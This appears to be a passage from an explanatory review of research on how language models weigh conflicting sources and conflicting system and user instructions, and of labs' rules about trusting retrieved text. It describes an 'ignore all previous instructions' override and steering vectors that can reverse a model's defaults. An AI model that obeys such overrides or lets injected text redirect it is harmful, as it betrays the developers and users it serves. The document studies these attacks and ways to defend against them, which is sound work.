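A search may also return two documents that contradict each other, such as the shop's current policy and a social media post quoting the old one. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which kinds of source models follow when this happens. They showed 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about an invented entity, such as a person, product or building. The tables differed in one detail, such as the nationality of someone called Sarah Kim, and the model had to choose between the two answers. Because the entities were invented, the models could not answer from memory.

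The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media account. They measured a preference as the change in an answer's probability when they added these names. If an answer's probability rises from 50% with no sources named to 65% when its table is attributed to a newspaper and the other to an individual, the preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. They showed the tables in both orders so that a tendency to choose the first one wouldn't be counted as a preference for its source.

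All 13 models preferred a named source to a table marked as having no source available. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

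Asking a model which sources it considers credible does not reliably reveal its default. When Schuster and colleagues asked without showing any tables, the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to its behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

Repeating a claim easily overturned the ranking. The researchers set one table from a government agency against a social media claim presented in three ways:

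| Social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two accounts | 6.2 points |
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 points |

When two accounts supported the social media claim in a single table, models still favoured the government agency. When the table appeared twice, every model favoured the social media claim, even if both copies came from the same account. A developer who tested the preference for the agency only against additional sources would therefore think it was robust.

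The researchers told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

They then trained a copy of one model, Gemma 3 4B, to ignore repetition. If *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the training minimised

0.2 *D*(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 *D*(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

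The first term keeps the copy's preferences close to the original's. The second trains the copy to answer a prompt containing a repeated table as the original answered it without the repetition. The training used only newspapers and individuals, while the test used government agencies, social media accounts and tables without a source. The trained model's test prompt also included an instruction to consider credibility, so the results show the combined effect of training and prompting.

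In the next table, positive numbers favour the government agency. The last column subtracts the effect of repetition from the preference without it.

| Agency's rival | Preference without repetition | Shift caused by repetition | Preference with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source, before | 29.6 | 45.9 | −16.3 |
| No source, after | 21.5 | 9.55 | 11.95 |
| Social media, before | 3.4 | 33.2 | −29.8 |
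| Social media, after | 9.1 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

After the training, repetition no longer reversed either preference. But the model preferred the agency's claim to a repeated social media claim by only about two points, so it was close to indifferent. Schuster and colleagues tested the training on one small model with two-option questions, and they don't know whether it works in more realistic settings.

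They point out that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment. In a real search system, duplicates are harder to recognise, and removing them without regard to their sources could discard useful information. The result for the single table with two accounts suggests that developers could instead merge matching documents into one entry that lists all their sources.

### Following an instruction and believing a source

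A web page can contain a false claim, such as a wrong dose, or an unwanted command, such as one to forward the user's emails. To reject the command, a model needs to work out who is entitled to give it instructions. To reject the claim, it needs to judge whether the claim is true, and authority doesn't settle that. A shop owner can tell a model to answer in French but can't make a wrong dose correct by putting it in the prompt. (The returns policy is a special case, because the owner's decision is what makes it true.)

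A model can also follow an instruction about a source without treating the source as accurate, as with the "Bob said" prompts. So research on conflicting instructions applies to knowledge conflicts only by analogy, but the analogy is useful because researchers study both with the same tools.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions, one in the system message, which the developer writes, and one in the user's message. For example, one might ask for JSON, a structured data format, and the other for plain English. They used 41 pairs of instructions and tested each pair both ways, swapping which instruction went in which message. Every model obeyed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, but when there was, the models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time.

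Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate. When the user's message told it to ignore all previous instructions, the rate fell to 2% or less, and a more authoritative system message hardly raised it. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that gives system messages extra weight, authoritative wording raised the rate by 27 points, and the message to ignore instructions didn't cause a similar drop. These results only weakly support the claim that models are easier to push toward what they already favour, because the two wordings aren't equally strong pushes.

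The researchers then tried to steer Llama toward the system message in four of the conflicts. They trained a probe for each conflict and used the average of the four probes' directions as a steering vector. Steering at a strength of 7 raised the share of answers that followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The share hardly changed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and order, and it exceeded 65% in the other six.

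Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the direction as working both ways, but they give only one example of a push toward the user. The user had asked for JSON, and Llama was already providing it. At a strength of −5, Llama produced more elaborate JSON. Llama followed the user's instruction both before and after the push, so the example can't show that the vector can make it switch from the system message to the user. To test that, they would need to start with answers that follow the system message and measure how many switch.

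Steering also damaged some answers. In one test, the system message required the present tense and the user asked for the past tense. At a steering strength of 5, Llama switched to the future tense and told someone on a tight budget that they would not find any practical ways to save money. The scoring program counted this as a success because it checked mainly for past-tense verbs. In another test, Llama began with "Hello", as the system message required, then wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation and gave a much shorter explanation of photosynthesis than before.

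The 53.0% excludes answers that a filter flagged as broken. If all eight combinations counted equally, the reported rates would average at least 59%, so the filter probably removed more answers from the combinations where steering worked.

A probe's accuracy poorly predicted how well its direction would steer the model. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 15.6%. With another vector, 27.6% of answers appeared to follow the system message, but 98.3% of all answers were repetitive loops.

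A better method can still overcome a strong default. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports raising compliance with the system message from below 18% to between 70% and 92% in Llama and Qwen models. On a broader benchmark, its method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 11.4 to 38.3, while an instruction in the prompt raised it only to 14.4. The method also raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 42.8 to 63.8, close to the 65.2 that a retraining method achieved.

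### What laboratories tell their models about sources

OpenAI's published rules deal mainly with instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority unless a user or developer grants it, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information.

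Under the same rules, models should consider where instructions come from. A guidance file for coding agents in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow new security procedures on a company wiki page that someone has tampered with. The model should notice that the procedures include disabling two-factor authentication, and check with the user before acting. A model that always deferred to the wiki because the user trusts it would make the company less secure.

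OpenAI replaced these rules on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version adds a section on how models should use saved memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, and quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its models don't yet fully follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

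*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., Anthropic, 2026) deals more directly with belief. It allows Claude to trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and asks it to be sceptical of unreliable websites. It also asks Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information rather than as commands. It adds that Anthropic may give Claude separate guidance on how to weigh search results by reliability.

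The public may not be able to see all of that guidance. The programmer Simon Willison concluded that Anthropic leaves important parts of Claude's system prompt unpublished, including its web search and citation guidelines, but he relied on Claude's description of its own prompt.

The published part does cover outdated memory. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. For current events, Claude should give the latest information it has, note that this may be out of date and suggest a web search. If it can't check a claim about a later event, it should neither confirm nor deny it. If a user told it that Spain had beaten Argentina in the World Cup final that July, Claude would therefore follow neither its memory nor the user. In an answer-swap test, this sensible reply would count as "neither".

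### Should a good default be easy to reverse?

One objection to making models steerable in both directions is that a strong preference for accurate sources is a safeguard. If that preference is easy to reverse, people who want the model to spread false information can reverse it too. On this view, developers should make good defaults harder to change, as Schuster and colleagues did when they trained a model to ignore repetition.

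Anthropic has built a similar asymmetry into its rules for Claude. When text in a user's message claims to come from the business running the service, Claude should be wary if the text would unlock behaviour that is normally off limits, but less so if it asks for more caution. For example, Claude can follow an unverified request to avoid swearing even if the real system prompt allows swearing.

The objection is convincing if the default tracks accuracy, but in these experiments it often tracks things like the type of source, its position in the prompt or how often a claim appears. Schuster and colleagues warn that interest groups can capture institutions, and that individuals are sometimes more credible than official bodies. A model's memory also goes out of date. If such a default is hard to reverse, it is also hard to correct when it favours the wrong source.

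It therefore matters who can change which source a model follows. Ideally, a developer could, but text in a retrieved page or a user's message could not. Something like this seems possible for instructions, since Google's Gemma 4 31B followed the system message at a high rate under every wording Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried. The conflicts they tested concerned format and style, though, so a false claim might still mislead the model. And when a model's weights are public, anyone with the hardware to run it can add a steering vector.

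### Checking a control before relying on it

A control that works in one direction may fail in the other. In Bae and colleagues' tests on capital cities, steering could push the largest Llama model toward memory but hardly ever toward context. A developer who tested only steering toward memory wouldn't know that the vector could rarely make the model accept a correction in the context.

The test should also cover unfamiliar material. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) steered models toward one programming language or library while the prompt asked for another. Steering often overrode the prompt for popular choices, such as Python and NumPy, but was weaker and less consistent for rarer ones, such as CuPy. Its effects were strongest and most uneven in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A company's internal policy may be closer to CuPy than to Python in how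 familiar it is to the model, so success on well-known facts is not enough.

A model's default preference can change with the questions and the wording of the prompt, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B and o4-mini, so developers need to measure it on their own task with the final prompt. The test set should include true and false documents in roughly the proportions users will encounter, because the proportion determines whether a push helps.

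The test should also include questions with no conflict. Llama lost correct answers on such questions when Lou and colleagues pushed it, and a test with only conflicts would have missed those losses.

Finally, the model should tell the user when its sources disagree. OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly say that when a model has to guess whether to follow instructions from a tool, it should proceed on its best guess and clearly flag the assumption. Models don't reliably report such conflicts, and the small Qwen model in *Hidden Commitment* usually picked a document without mentioning the conflict. Schuster and colleagues also found that models rarely abstain when given the option. They added the answer "Can't be answered" to questions that nothing in the tables could settle, and eight of the 13 models gave it less than 10% of the probability on average.

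Disclosing a conflict between sources doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right one. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, Gemma 3 27B commented on the conflict in 34% of its answers but gave the system message almost no extra weight, perhaps because its prompt format has no separate place for one. Disclosure still gives the user a reason to check. A customer told only "30 days" may not learn that the policy has changed until the shop refuses the return. If the answer also says that the current policy allows 14 days and that the 30-day limit comes from an older source, the customer can ask the shop which applies to an earlier purchase.
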